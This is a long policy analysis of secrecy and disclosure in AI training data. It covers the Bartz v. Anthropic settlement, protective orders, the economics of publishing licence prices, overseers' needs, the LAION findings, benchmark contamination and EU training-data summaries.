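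The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on 20 July, approved a settlement that covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before fees and costs. It requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated copies of those works. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that authors can search the list of works on the settlement's website. By 16 April, rights holders had claimed 91.3 percent of the works.

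The parties could not have kept this settlement secret. It was a class action: a few authors sued on behalf of everyone in the same position, so the agreement would bind thousands of people who had not negotiated it. A judge had to decide whether the terms were fair, and class members had the right to be notified and to object or leave. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential members. By contrast, when a newspaper's secret licence prevents a freelancer from finding out about her own photographs, nobody has to notify her or ask a judge whether the deal is fair to her.

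Even so, the list shows which books Anthropic downloaded, not which ones it trained its models on. In the settlement, Anthropic states that no part of the two pirate libraries was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. An author who finds her novel on the list can tell that Anthropic copied it and that she may be owed money, but not whether Claude was trained on it.

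An author who does not find her novel on the list learns even less. The number of works listed is about 7 percent of the number of copies Anthropic downloaded, although some of those copies were probably duplicates. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that most of the pirated works were ineligible because they were foreign or had no US copyright registration. The court confirmed that authors whose works are not listed keep their claims. In the hush money model, these authors are later claimants, who learn from the publicity that they may have a case.

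Some filings remained under seal until 21 January 2026, 19 days before the deadline for leaving the settlement. Two objectors argued that this made the notice period too short, but the court found that authors could already read its main rulings and had enough information to decide. The public can see the works and the total price, but the publishing contracts that authors and publishers submit in disputes over how to divide the money will stay confidential.

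### Lawsuits that ended in licences

In June 2024 the three major record labels sued Suno and Udio, whose AI models generate songs, for copying their recordings. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. The parties announced licences for new music services along with the settlements, but did not publish the amounts paid.

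The public knew a good deal about the dispute by then. In its August 2024 reply to the lawsuit, Suno told the court that its training data included practically every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet. Independent musicians filed their own class actions against both companies in June 2025, before any of the labels settled. If Suno had licensed the labels' music from the start, it would not have had to answer their lawsuit, and those musicians might have had less evidence for their claims.

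A public lawsuit reduces what a secret settlement is worth. Suppose a music generator copied recordings from a major label and 200 small ones, and a lawsuit from any small label would cost it $100,000. If keeping its settlement with the major label secret cut the chance that each small label sues from 30 to 10 percent, secrecy would save the generator $4 million on average. But once the small labels have read about the major label's lawsuit, hiding the settlement may barely change that chance. The parties then have more reason to hide the price than the settlement itself.

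A settlement that includes a licence could weaken disclosure laws that require less detail about licensed data. Suppose a developer scrapes a record label's catalogue, trains a model on it, and later settles by buying a licence that covers the earlier copying. It could then argue that the recordings are licensed data and stop naming a source it would otherwise have had to list. AB 412's exemption for fully licensed models might have allowed something similar, because the bill, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, set no deadline for obtaining the licences.

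A legislature could close this gap by limiting any exemption to data that the developer licensed before training on it. The developer would still benefit from the licence when it trained its next model, but it could not use the settlement to hide its earlier training without permission.

### Protective orders over training data

A lawsuit can reveal much more about training data than a public summary does, but often only to the opposing party. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a protective order for good cause, limiting who may see the documents the parties exchange in discovery before trial.

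In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed to rules under which their lawyers could inspect its training data at its office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. Such rules let a rights holder test a developer's claims without giving the dataset to a competitor. But if the lawyers notice a stranger's photographs in the data, the rules will normally stop them from telling her. She would have to sue without knowing what they had found.

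Both sides often want the protective order, the developer to protect its secrets and the claimant to get the documents quickly. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) estimates that federal judges grant 95 to 97 percent of joint requests. More than half of the judges who considered at least 25 such requests never refused one. One of the researchers said in Stanford Law School's *New Data on an Old Problem* (2024) that in a lawsuit between two sides "there's no constituency for transparency". Some appeals courts require the judge to check for good cause even when the parties agree, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore many AI developers, largely accepts the parties' agreement.

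These orders can do serious harm when the hidden facts concern safety. Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt, and in 2011 a protective order stopped her parents from sharing evidence that the car's ignition switch was defective. General Motors did not recall the cars until 2014, and investigators eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths. A former chief lawyer for the US road safety regulator told Reuters that the agency could have acted sooner with the Meltons' evidence. A protective order covering training data could at least let lawyers report a suspected false disclosure to the authority that enforces the disclosure law.

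A protective order can also outlast the case. The *Bartz* settlement ended the authors' claims over the listed works but let the parties keep enforcing the protective order. What the authors' lawyers learned about Anthropic's data from protected documents therefore remains confidential unless those documents became public in some other way.

Protective orders do not usually stop a company from publishing its own information, so a developer could not rely on one to avoid a statutory duty to disclose. In principle, the law also limits secrecy more strictly for documents filed with a court than for discovery. *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-24* (Engstrom, 2026) proposes a single federal standard for sealing, based on the existing presumption of public access. This standard might make more of the evidence in AI cases public, but only where the parties had put that evidence before a judge.

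### A licence may have nothing to hide

The comparison with settlements can be unfair to licences, because a settlement starts with an accusation, even if the defendant denies it. A newspaper that owns its whole archive and licenses it to a developer for a fair price has wronged nobody. In the hush money example, the defendant pays the extra $200,000 only because a second person has a claim. If nobody else had one, the defendant would gain nothing from silence and would pay nothing for it.

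Developers and publishers with clean licences still ask for secrecy, so they must have reasons other than hiding harm, such as keeping rivals away from a good source. A legislature should therefore not treat a confidentiality clause as evidence of wrongdoing. In Daughety and Reinganum's 2002 model, secrecy attracts a wide range of defendants, so even a secret settlement does not by itself show that the defendant was especially culpable.

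Secrecy about training data can also cause a different kind of harm. Florida and Texas restrict secrecy about dangers to health and safety, where hiding the danger can lead to more injuries. A photographer whose pictures are in a licensed archive without her permission may lose a fee. Her loss matters, but it is a weaker reason to override a contract than the risk of injury from a rifle that fires by itself.

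In one respect, though, outsiders are worse off with a licence than with a settlement. A settled lawsuit usually leaves a public complaint that names the defendant and describes what it allegedly did, but there may be no public document of a licence if the parties don't announce it. A photographer may have no reason to suspect that a developer has her pictures, whereas a woman hurt by a rifle at least knows she is hurt and can search court records for similar cases.

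A legislature could void only those confidentiality clauses that conceal a wrong, as Florida does with clauses that conceal public hazards. Honest parties could keep their secrets, but a newspaper that licensed photographs it did not own to a developer could not hold the developer to secrecy. However, the photographer could invoke the rule only after she learned of the licence, and the developer would have little reason to tell her, since it might owe her money too.

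## Whether publishing licence terms helps or harms the market

A licence can affect the next publisher to negotiate one even if it wrongs nobody. Suppose a developer offers a small publisher $1,500 a book to train on 200 titles. The publisher would take as little as $1,000 a book, so it accepts, for a total of $300,000, though the developer would have paid up to $5,000 a book. If the publisher had known that a competitor got $5,000 a book, it might have held out for the same rate, or $1 million in total.

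Simon (2024), in *We need clarity about the deals between AI companies and news publishers*, argues that secrecy hurts small publishers most, because they may be unable to afford the consultants a large group would hire to value its archive. Small AI companies have a similar problem as buyers, and may overpay or decide that scraping is simpler. Opponents of publishing prices reply that publicity can deter deals and help companies on one side of the market avoid competing with each other.

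### The recorded deals and their prices

Nobody has a full count of AI licences. *AI licensing strategy for UK publishers* (Woods, 2026) used a tracker of 73 publicly known deals in May 2026. In June, *AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026) recorded more than 90, close to the 91 that Media and the Machine counted. Jurcys and Fenwick give a much higher figure of about 280 for April 2026, but it deserves less weight because the web page they cite dates from February 2025.

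Media and the Machine found 12 new deals in 2023, 28 in 2024 and fewer in 2025, and projected 36 for 2026. News accounts for 48 of the 91 deals, music and other audio for 16, and images and video for 12.

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, examined 73 public data deals and found no disclosed value for 57 of them, or 78 percent. In eight, even the buyer was unknown. The disclosed values totalled at least $677.3 million.

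Quartz (2026) and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) collect some of the best-documented prices. Most of these prices come from journalists or from what companies tell their shareholders.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | Wall Street Journal report |
| Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year | Press reports before Reddit sold shares to the public |
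| Shutterstock and several large technology companies | $25 million to $50 million each | Shutterstock's finance chief |
| The New York Times and Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | Wall Street Journal report |
| Wiley and an unnamed technology company | $23 million | Wiley's filing for shareholders |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years | Authors and the Authors Guild |

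The HarperCollins price became public in November 2024 because the publisher needed its authors' permission. The Authors Guild revealed the price, and Barcott (2025), in *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data is Eroding Big Tech's...*, compares the Guild to sports agents who leak one player's contract to raise the value of the next. Barcott works for a group that campaigns for AI transparency and has signed up with an agency that licenses books for training.

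Leaked prices can be wrong. Quartz puts Axel Springer's deal with OpenAI at about $13 million a year, while Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)* gives $1 million to $5 million. The same list shows "$450M ARR" (annual recurring revenue) as the price of both the Taylor & Francis and Financial Times deals. That figure seems to be the revenue of Mercor, a company that hires experts to write training data. A publisher that used this list as a benchmark could badly misjudge the value of its own archive.

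An accurate announcement can also go out of date. Disney and OpenAI announced a deal that combined the use of more than 200 characters with a $1 billion equity investment. According to Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026), the deal effectively ended when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, in March 2026.

Outsiders can sometimes guess who has signed a licence, even if they can't guess the price. Many websites have a public file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that 484 sites stopped blocking OpenAI's crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Some belonged to publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI. A few smaller publishers also lifted their blocks without announcing a deal, which could mean they had signed one privately.

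### How publicity could stop a deal

A developer may refuse to pay one publisher a high price if it expects other publishers to find out. Suppose it already pays 20 publishers $1 million a year each. A medical publisher asks for $3 million a year for an archive that is worth $6 million a year to the developer. If the price stays secret, the developer signs and gains $3 million a year.

If the price becomes public, some of the other 20 publishers will ask for more when their licences come up for renewal. Suppose ten of them each get another $500,000 a year. The medical archive would then cost the developer $8 million a year, $5 million of which would go to other publishers. Those ten would benefit from publicity if the deal went ahead, but the developer can foresee the extra cost and declines, so neither they nor the medical publisher gains anything.

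This would matter most for unusually valuable archives. An ordinary publisher asking for the usual $1 million gives the others no reason to renegotiate.

Little direct evidence exists on whether publishing terms deters AI licensing. STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing* reports that the number of publishers active in AI licensing was set to almost double in a year. The market has therefore grown while most prices stayed private, but this growth cannot show what would happen if the law required developers to publish them. Two older markets provide better evidence.

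### What happened to Danish concrete

In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual companies actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Builders could already see list prices, but the companies gave confidential discounts, which averaged 25 to 31 percent in the figures the authority later collected. The authority hoped that builders would use the information to shop around and push prices down.

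*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that prices rose instead. The authority collected invoices from 18 production sites in three regions and published each site's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices. From January to October 1994, average prices for the two grades of concrete it tracked rose by 19 percent, while consumer prices rose by 1.9 percent over roughly the same period.

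The change was clearest around Aarhus, Denmark. The authority released its first figures on 8 April and the next on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at four nearby sites rose by 20 to 25 percent and then roughly levelled off. The variation in these sites' prices around the average fell from up to 30 percent to only 2 to 4 percent, and the largest discounts disappeared.

Albaek and colleagues think that publication made secret discounts pointless. Suppose two companies each sell 100 loads of concrete a month at a profit of 1,000 kroner a load, so each makes 100,000 kroner. If one secretly cuts its price by 300 kroner a load and takes 60 loads from the other, it makes 700 kroner on each of 160 loads, or 112,000 kroner a month. Once its rival matches the cut, it sells 100 loads again and makes only 70,000 kroner a month.

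| When the rival finds out | Gain before the rival matches | Loss afterwards | Result over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ten months | 120,000 kroner | 60,000 kroner | 60,000 kroner gain |
| After three months | 36,000 kroner | 270,000 kroner | 234,000 kroner loss |

A company will not cut its price if it expects its rival to find out about the cut quickly. The two companies need not meet or agree on anything, because each can check the other's prices in the authority's newsletter. The concrete companies' trade association could hardly have provided the same service, since a company that gives secret discounts has reason to lie about them.

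Higher demand for concrete, the most obvious rival explanation, doesn't account for the price rise. Danish construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20 percent in 1994, but it remained below its 1991 level and the industry had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987, when production was more than 50 percent higher than in 1994, plants used only about 41 percent of their capacity and delivery lorries 62 percent. Higher costs don't explain the rise either, because wages and energy prices barely changed and cement became cheaper.

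Regional differences also fit the theory. Prices rose less around Copenhagen, where the authority published figures for only half the production sites, and in Northern Jutland, where the sites were so far apart that they may have competed little even before the figures were published.

The study still has gaps. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from regions where the authority published nothing, and the authority would not give them its figures from before January 1994, so they could compare only prices from after publication began, with seven observations for each site. They also had no data on each company's costs. Their explanation is persuasive mainly because prices jumped so soon after publication and other explanations fit the evidence poorly.

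The authority stopped publishing in 1996. It accepted that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had gone up. Albaek and colleagues also cite two studies of American railways that concluded that grain freight rates rose after Congress made railways disclose the terms of individual contracts.

### What happened to American hospital prices

Hospitals and insurers in the United States used to keep their negotiated prices secret, often under confidentiality clauses. A federal rule that took effect in January 2021 requires each hospital to publish the rates it has agreed with each insurer.

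The American Hospital Association sued to stop the rule. In *American Hospital Association v. Azar*, it argued that the government could demand only hospitals' standard list prices, and that making hospitals publish negotiated rates violated the First Amendment. A federal district court rejected these arguments in June 2020, and an appeals court agreed that December. The appeals court judged the First Amendment claim under the relaxed test for factual commercial disclosures, which supporters of AB 2013 want courts to apply to xAI.

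Some in the industry also argued that negotiated rates were trade secrets. Research supported by CHCF, a California health foundation, found the legal basis for this claim dubious (CHCF, 2021). A US legislature seeking to publish AI licence prices would therefore have a useful precedent, although an AI developer could still argue that its choice of data reveals more about its product than a hospital's rates reveal about its services.

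A study of the first ten months found that only about a third of hospitals had complied, according to NPR's *Hospitals are posting prices for patients. It's mostly industry using the data* (2026). The maximum fine was at first $300 a day, or $109,500 a year, which is very little for a large hospital. The government later raised it to as much as $5,500 a day for the largest hospitals. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it notified 27 hospitals that it would fine them.

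CMS, the federal agency that enforces the hospital price transparency rule, finalised changes in November 2025 that require hospitals to disclose actual prices in a form that is easier to compare (CMS, 2025). *Hospital price transparency in 2026* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that hundreds of hospitals received warning letters in the first half of 2026, but only one was fined.

The evidence on hospital prices is more encouraging than the evidence from Denmark. TechTarget describes a study that found prices tended to fall more where more hospitals disclosed them. Yaraghi and Pan (2025), in *The hospital price transparency rule is working, but patients still need help*, report measurable effects, but only for some patients seeking particular services. Patients paying their own bills were more likely to use the information.

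NPR found that hospital groups and insurers use published hospital price data more than patients do, mostly in negotiations with each other. This could push prices in either direction. Suppose an insurer pays three hospitals $1,000, $1,200 and $2,000 for the same scan, an average of $1,400. Once the rates are public, the cheapest hospital asks for $1,200 and the insurer asks the most expensive to accept $1,500. If both succeed, the average falls to $1,300. If the cheapest hospital gets its increase but the most expensive is the only one in its town and refuses the cut, the average rises to about $1,467.

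Published licence prices could have the same mixed effect. Publishers who are paid less than others for similar material would ask for more, while developers would try to pay the others less. As with hospitals, large companies with analysts would be best able to use the figures. A small publisher would probably need a trade association or collecting society to interpret them, much as the Authors Guild helped authors by making the HarperCollins price public.

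Danish builders already knew who sold concrete, and patients knew which hospitals were nearby, so neither market is evidence of what happens when the law requires developers to name their licensors. The results bear mainly on whether the parties to a licence should be able to keep its price private.

### When there are few buyers

In Denmark, a few companies sold concrete to many builders. AI licensing is closer to the reverse, with a few developers buying from many rights holders. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues studied, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Perplexity together accounted for more than 40 percent. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that rights holders have less negotiating power where a few large developers dominate.

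If publication helps the concentrated side of a market, published licence prices could help developers pay less. A developer that knew its rivals paid $1 million for a news archive would have little reason to offer $2 million. But the effect may be weaker than in the Danish concrete market, because a builder buys each load of concrete from only one company, whereas a publisher can license the same archive to several developers. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, most licences are non-exclusive, so developers may seldom bid against each other. The danger is greater for exclusive licences, because one developer's purchase shuts out the rest.

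A published price could also become a standard offer that developers rarely exceed. Open Data Labs lists a 2025 deal in which Johns Hopkins University Press licensed books at $5,000 a title, the same price that HarperCollins authors had revealed the year before. The match may be a coincidence, and the list has errors. If the HarperCollins price influenced the later one, it could have either raised or limited what the university press received.

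The music market looks more like the Danish concrete market, because three major record labels control much of it. If an AI music company had to publish what it paid each label, every label could check whether the others had accepted less. A rule that helped small newspapers negotiate could therefore make music licences more expensive.

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that most publishers can't get confidential one-to-one deals, and recommends mandatory transparency about deal terms. It also suggests collective bargaining and licences at rates set by law. Those two measures would address buyer concentration more directly than publishing prices would, because a local newspaper that learns what OpenAI paid News Corp still can't make OpenAI negotiate with it.

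Higher licence prices would probably have little effect on what people pay to use AI. The UK Government estimates that worldwide revenue from training datasets was about 1 percent of worldwide investment in AI in 2024. Small developers could still struggle to pay more, especially if they need specialised data that they can't get for free.

### Comparing a book with a photograph

Concrete of a given grade is much the same whoever makes it, so Danish companies could easily compare prices. Licensed works differ much more. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report prices of €0.30 to €2 for a music track, $1 to $4 for a minute of video and 2 to 4 cents for a stock image. Even two similar archives can be worth different amounts to the same developer, depending on what data the developer already has.

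These differences make it harder for developers or labels to coordinate, but they make a published price less useful to a small publisher. At stock image rates, the 900,000 photographs in the invented Irish licence would be worth only $18,000 to $36,000. News photographs with dates, places and captions might be worth far more to a developer, or less if the developer already had plenty of similar ones.

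The price may also leave out part of the payment. News Corp received credits for using OpenAI's technology as well as cash, so a publisher that wanted only cash could not compare its own offer with the headline figure. Some publishers also expect an AI service to send them readers. Brookings reports that people using AI services were at first much more likely to click through to publishers with licences, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025. A publisher considering a lower fee in return for links would benefit more from those traffic figures than from knowing what another publisher charged.

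To make prices comparable, the law would also have to require developers to publish the amount of material, the permitted uses, the length of the licence and any non-cash payment. That would reveal much more of the contract than the price alone and make it easier for competitors to copy the deal.

A regulator could instead publish price ranges for each type of work without naming the parties. A small book publisher could learn, for example, that most recent licences cost $2,000 to $6,000 a title, while developers could not tell which of their rivals had paid more. Each group would need enough deals to keep individual prices private. If the regulator published the average of only two prices, each seller could use its own to work out the other's.

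The regulator would also have to wait before publishing. The Danish figures were typically three months old when they appeared, and prices still rose. Since many AI licences last one to three years, publishing after three months would reveal terms still in force. Waiting until most licences had expired would hide current prices better, but the market changes so quickly that publishers might learn little from three-year-old figures.

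Published prices would do little for most of the people who made the works. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found no payment to the original creators in 17 of the 24 major deals they list. *Le Monde*'s journalists are an exception, as they receive 25 percent of the newspaper's AI licensing revenue. They need to know the total to check their share, but the newspaper can tell them without publishing it.

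### Could a known licence weaken a fair use defence?

A US developer may have a legal reason to hide even the existence of a licence. When courts decide whether copying is fair use, they consider its effect on the potential market for the work. If other developers pay to train on books, an author whose book was copied for free can argue that she lost a fee.

Courts have accepted similar arguments. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the oil company's scientists had photocopied journal articles for their own use. A federal appeals court held that this was not fair use, partly because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission to copy them.

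Barcott argues that the growth of AI licensing has badly damaged developers' defence. He cites an expert report that Anthropic filed in court. In it, the economist Steven Peterson described a competitive market for licences covering the data that advanced language models need as "impracticable". Dozens of public deals make it harder to argue that developers cannot license anything, but they do not show that a developer could license everything a large model needs, which is closer to what Peterson was arguing about.

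The argument from licensing can also be circular. An author is entitled to a fee only if the developer needs her permission, so the loss of a fee does not by itself prove that permission was needed. In June 2025, three months after Barcott's article appeared, the judges in the *Bartz* case against Anthropic and the *Kadrey* case against Meta refused to count lost fees for AI training as market harm. The judge in *Kadrey* was more concerned that AI-generated books might flood the market and reduce sales of books written by people, a harm that does not depend on whether anyone sells licences.

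Another judge had taken a different view that February in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. He counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross, which had used Thomson Reuters' material to build a competing legal search tool. Until higher courts settle the question, a developer could reasonably worry that its licences will help someone sue it.

An author who sues can ask for the developer's licences in discovery, usually under a protective order, so a licence kept from the public may still be used in court. Secrecy is more likely to affect authors who are still deciding whether to sue. It may also matter more for unusual kinds of data. Disclosing another news licence would add little to the 48 that the newsletter Media and the Machine has already counted. The newsletter also mentions an AI company that paid for a database of dog barks. For a seller of animal recordings, that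 report may be the first sign that a market exists.

Developers' behaviour suggests this worry does not usually stop them from announcing deals. OpenAI has announced 24 licences, more than any other developer, while defending its training as fair use. Anthropic had announced none by June 2026, although a data seller told Media and the Machine that he thought it had paid for content privately.

A developer that fears the legal consequences more than OpenAI does might refuse to sign a licence it must disclose, and the publisher would then lose the fee. But letting the parties hide the licence for this reason would protect the developer at the expense of other rights holders.

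## What outside overseers lose when licensed data is not disclosed

Secrecy about a licence also affects people who don't buy or sell training data, including the regulators, researchers, journalists and campaign groups who check whether AI models are lawful and safe to use. Most of them cannot see what a model learned from, and for licensed text the EU form may show them only a ticked box.

How much outside overseers lose depends on what they are checking. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the least information needed to achieve each aim of disclosure laws. When a law requires less than that, the paper calls the shortfall a "specification gap". Some aims need only a description of the data, such as where it came from and how the developer cleaned it. Others need access to the data itself, which could be a sample, the whole dataset, or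 "membership access", a yes-or-no answer about whether a particular document is in the dataset.

The table applies this approach to the EU form's question about licences and extends it to illegal images, which Shen and colleagues do not discuss.

| What an overseer wants to know | Least information needed | What a ticked "Text" or "Image" box adds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use this book or photograph? | A yes-or-no answer about that work | Nothing |
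| Did the developer have permission for what it used? | Details of its licences | At least one licence exists |
| Is this person's data in the training set? | A yes-or-no answer about that person | Nothing |
| Does the data contain illegal images? | Access to the files | Nothing |
| Does the data represent different groups fairly? | A large random sample, or all the data | Nothing |
| Did the model see these test questions in training? | A yes-or-no answer about those questions | Nothing |

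### Copyright and personal data

Suppose a newspaper licenses its articles from 2015 onwards, but the developer trains on the archive back to 1995. The developer can still truthfully tick the box for licensed text. To find the breach, someone would have to compare the licence with the data. The newspaper could do this if it had negotiated the right to an audit. A regulator could too, but it would need a reason to pick this licence out of dozens.

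Shen and colleagues think regulators may have to rely on complaints from data owners, because it is hard to verify that a developer licensed everything it used. The newspaper could complain if it suspected a breach, but a freelance photographer who has never heard of the licence could not.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary will help rights holders assess which types of content a developer used and how far it respected the EU's conditions for mining text and data. A ticked box tells them that the developer licensed some text, but only a right to request information, like the one in AB 412, would answer the photographer's question about her own pictures.

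Privacy regulators can't rely on a platform's licence to show that the people who posted there agreed to AI training. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that privacy watchdogs can't assess whether a model might have learned from sensitive information if they can't see what data developers use.

EU data protection authorities can order a developer to answer their questions, so they depend less on the public summary than a researcher does. They still have to decide which developers to question, because their staff is limited. A licence with a dating site would justify an inquiry much sooner than one with a dictionary publisher, but both appear as "Text" on the EU form.

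The licensor's name would not tell a woman whether the data included her own messages from the dating site. She would need membership access, meaning a way to check whether particular content is in the data, and Shen and colleagues say no current policy requires this for personal information. Membership can also be hard to define, because a developer might search for her exact words and find nothing even though the data contained a paraphrase or a translation.

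### Illegal images in an open dataset

The best-known discovery of illegal material in AI training data depended on public access. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to web images, with captions. Several developers used parts of it to train image generators.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's dataset included links to child sexual abuse material. He narrowed the search with the safety scores LAION had published for each image. He then used software to compare images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, so nobody had to look through billions of pictures. He identified more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

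Thiel did not need permission, because anyone could download the list. If a developer had licensed the same images from a photo-sharing site and disclosed them only by ticking "Image", Thiel would have had nothing to search. With the site's name, he would have known where to look, but he would still have needed the files.

A licensed newspaper archive is much less likely to contain images of child abuse, because editors chose what went into it. The risk is greater when a developer licenses material that users uploaded to a platform. A public list of links can help researchers remove these images, but it can also lead people to them. For finding and removing them, letting a child protection organisation check the files in confidence would be better than publishing the files.

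The EU form asks developers to describe how they removed illegal content, whatever its source. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its Apertus 1.5 models, describes software that detects toxic text before training. By contrast, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse material. xAI may have removed it anyway, but readers of the summary cannot tell.

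### Bias in the data and bias in the model

A researcher needs a list of sources to check whether a developer collected news from varied ones, and she needs to read some of the articles to judge how fairly they represent different groups. With a random sample of 1,000 articles, she could estimate, for example, the share about rural areas to within about three percentage points. The licence box contains neither a list of sources nor a sample of articles.

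Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can correct for gaps during training. Suppose a model learns from 90,000 articles in national newspapers and 10,000 in regional ones. If the developer counts each regional article nine times, the two groups have equal weight. Someone who saw only the number of articles would wrongly conclude that the national press had more influence on the model.

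Researchers can learn a lot about bias by studying a model's answers to their questions, without the developer's help. The training data matters when they want to explain what they find. If a chatbot consistently describes strikes from the employer's point of view, the cause might be a licensed group of newspapers with one owner or the developer's later fine-tuning, and the remedy depends on which it is.

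### Test questions and the FrontierMath contract

Researchers and developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A score can mislead if the questions were in the model's training data. Suppose a model could answer 60 percent of a 100-question test without having trained on any of the questions, but it has memorised the answers to 20 of them. It gets those 20 right and 48 of the other 80, for a score of 68.

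The author of a test can search the open web for copies of its questions, but cannot search a licensed archive of textbooks or exam papers. The box for licensed text does not show that the licensor publishes textbooks. Shen and colleagues conclude that outsiders need membership access to check for particular questions. It would also help if the developer described how it removed test material from its data, though outsiders could not fully verify the description.

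A contract has already delayed disclosure of a link between a developer and a benchmark. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper at about the same time.

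In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said that until around o3's launch, the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the benchmark or that OpenAI had access to much of it. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open, and he promised future contributors clearer information about funding and access. Epoch AI also prepared a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

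Readers needed to know about OpenAI's access to the problems to judge how much the score meant, although none of this shows that OpenAI trained on them. A verbal promise is hard for anyone else to check. The mathematicians who wrote the problems lost more. Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one, so they could not consider OpenAI's role when deciding whether to contribute.

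The EU form would not have revealed the arrangement, because it covers training data and OpenAI obtained these problems for testing. Still, the contract shows why it helps to consider each item separately. The problems had to stay secret, or future models could have learned the answers, but publishing the funder's name and its access to the problems would not have made the test less reliable.

### What developers have published in Europe

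Blankvoort and colleagues developed the most detailed method for judging how well developers complete the EU form. The method uses 242 metrics, such as whether a developer gives the dates on which it scraped websites. An evaluator scores each metric 0, 0.5 or 1, and scores for more important information carry more weight. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade depends on whether people can find and understand the information.

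Of the 242 metrics, 27 concern private datasets from third parties, and only four of these concern licensed data. The four cover whether the developer answered the question about licences, whether it gave the types of content, and whether each answer is accurate. Their combined weight is 8, out of 258 for private datasets as a whole. One metric about well-known datasets from brokers has a weight of 20.

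No metric covers the licensors' identities, because the form does not. An evaluator who cannot see the contracts also has no good way to judge whether the answers about licences are accurate.

When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None of the leading developers had published a summary. The AI Accountability Lab, which applies the method on its website, had found 39 by early August, just after enforcement began. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Enforcement probably encouraged developers to publish, although they also released many new models during the year.

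The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries. The French developer Pleias received A+ in both transparency and usefulness for its Baguettotron and Monad models. GPT-6 Astra received C+ in transparency and D+ in usefulness, and Phi-4 received D in transparency and F in usefulness. Twenty-seven summaries received D+ or lower in usefulness, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the highest grades went to small developers and public projects, so a lack of staff is unlikely to explain the low ones.

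Answers to the question about licences are hard to compare. The Swiss National AI Institute ticked "No" for Apertus 1.5. Bria AI, which makes image generators, reported that it trained Bria 3.2 only on licensed data. OpenAI ticked neither "Yes" nor "No" in its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* or its *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. It chose "Other" for GPT-6 Astra.

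| Model | Answer on licences from rights holders | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | No | B+ | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | All training data licensed | B+ | A+ |
| GPT-5.2 | Neither "Yes" nor "No" ticked | C+ | D+ |
| GPT-5.5 | Neither "Yes" nor "No" ticked | C+ | D+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Other" | C+ | D+ |

Other developers leave similar gaps. Kieran Maynard, who compares the summaries on his website, found that Google had answered only three of the form's six questions about sources. He treats the blanks as "not stated" because a blank does not necessarily mean "No".

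The grades do not isolate the effect of the lighter duty for licensed data. Apertus 1.5 and Bria 3.2 have the same grades, but a researcher learns very different things about their data. The Swiss institute names and links to the main public datasets it used, so she can download them and search for a court report or a test question. Bria AI does not have to name the owner of any image. It scored 100 percent for its answers on private datasets in the January assessment because it gave the information the form required.

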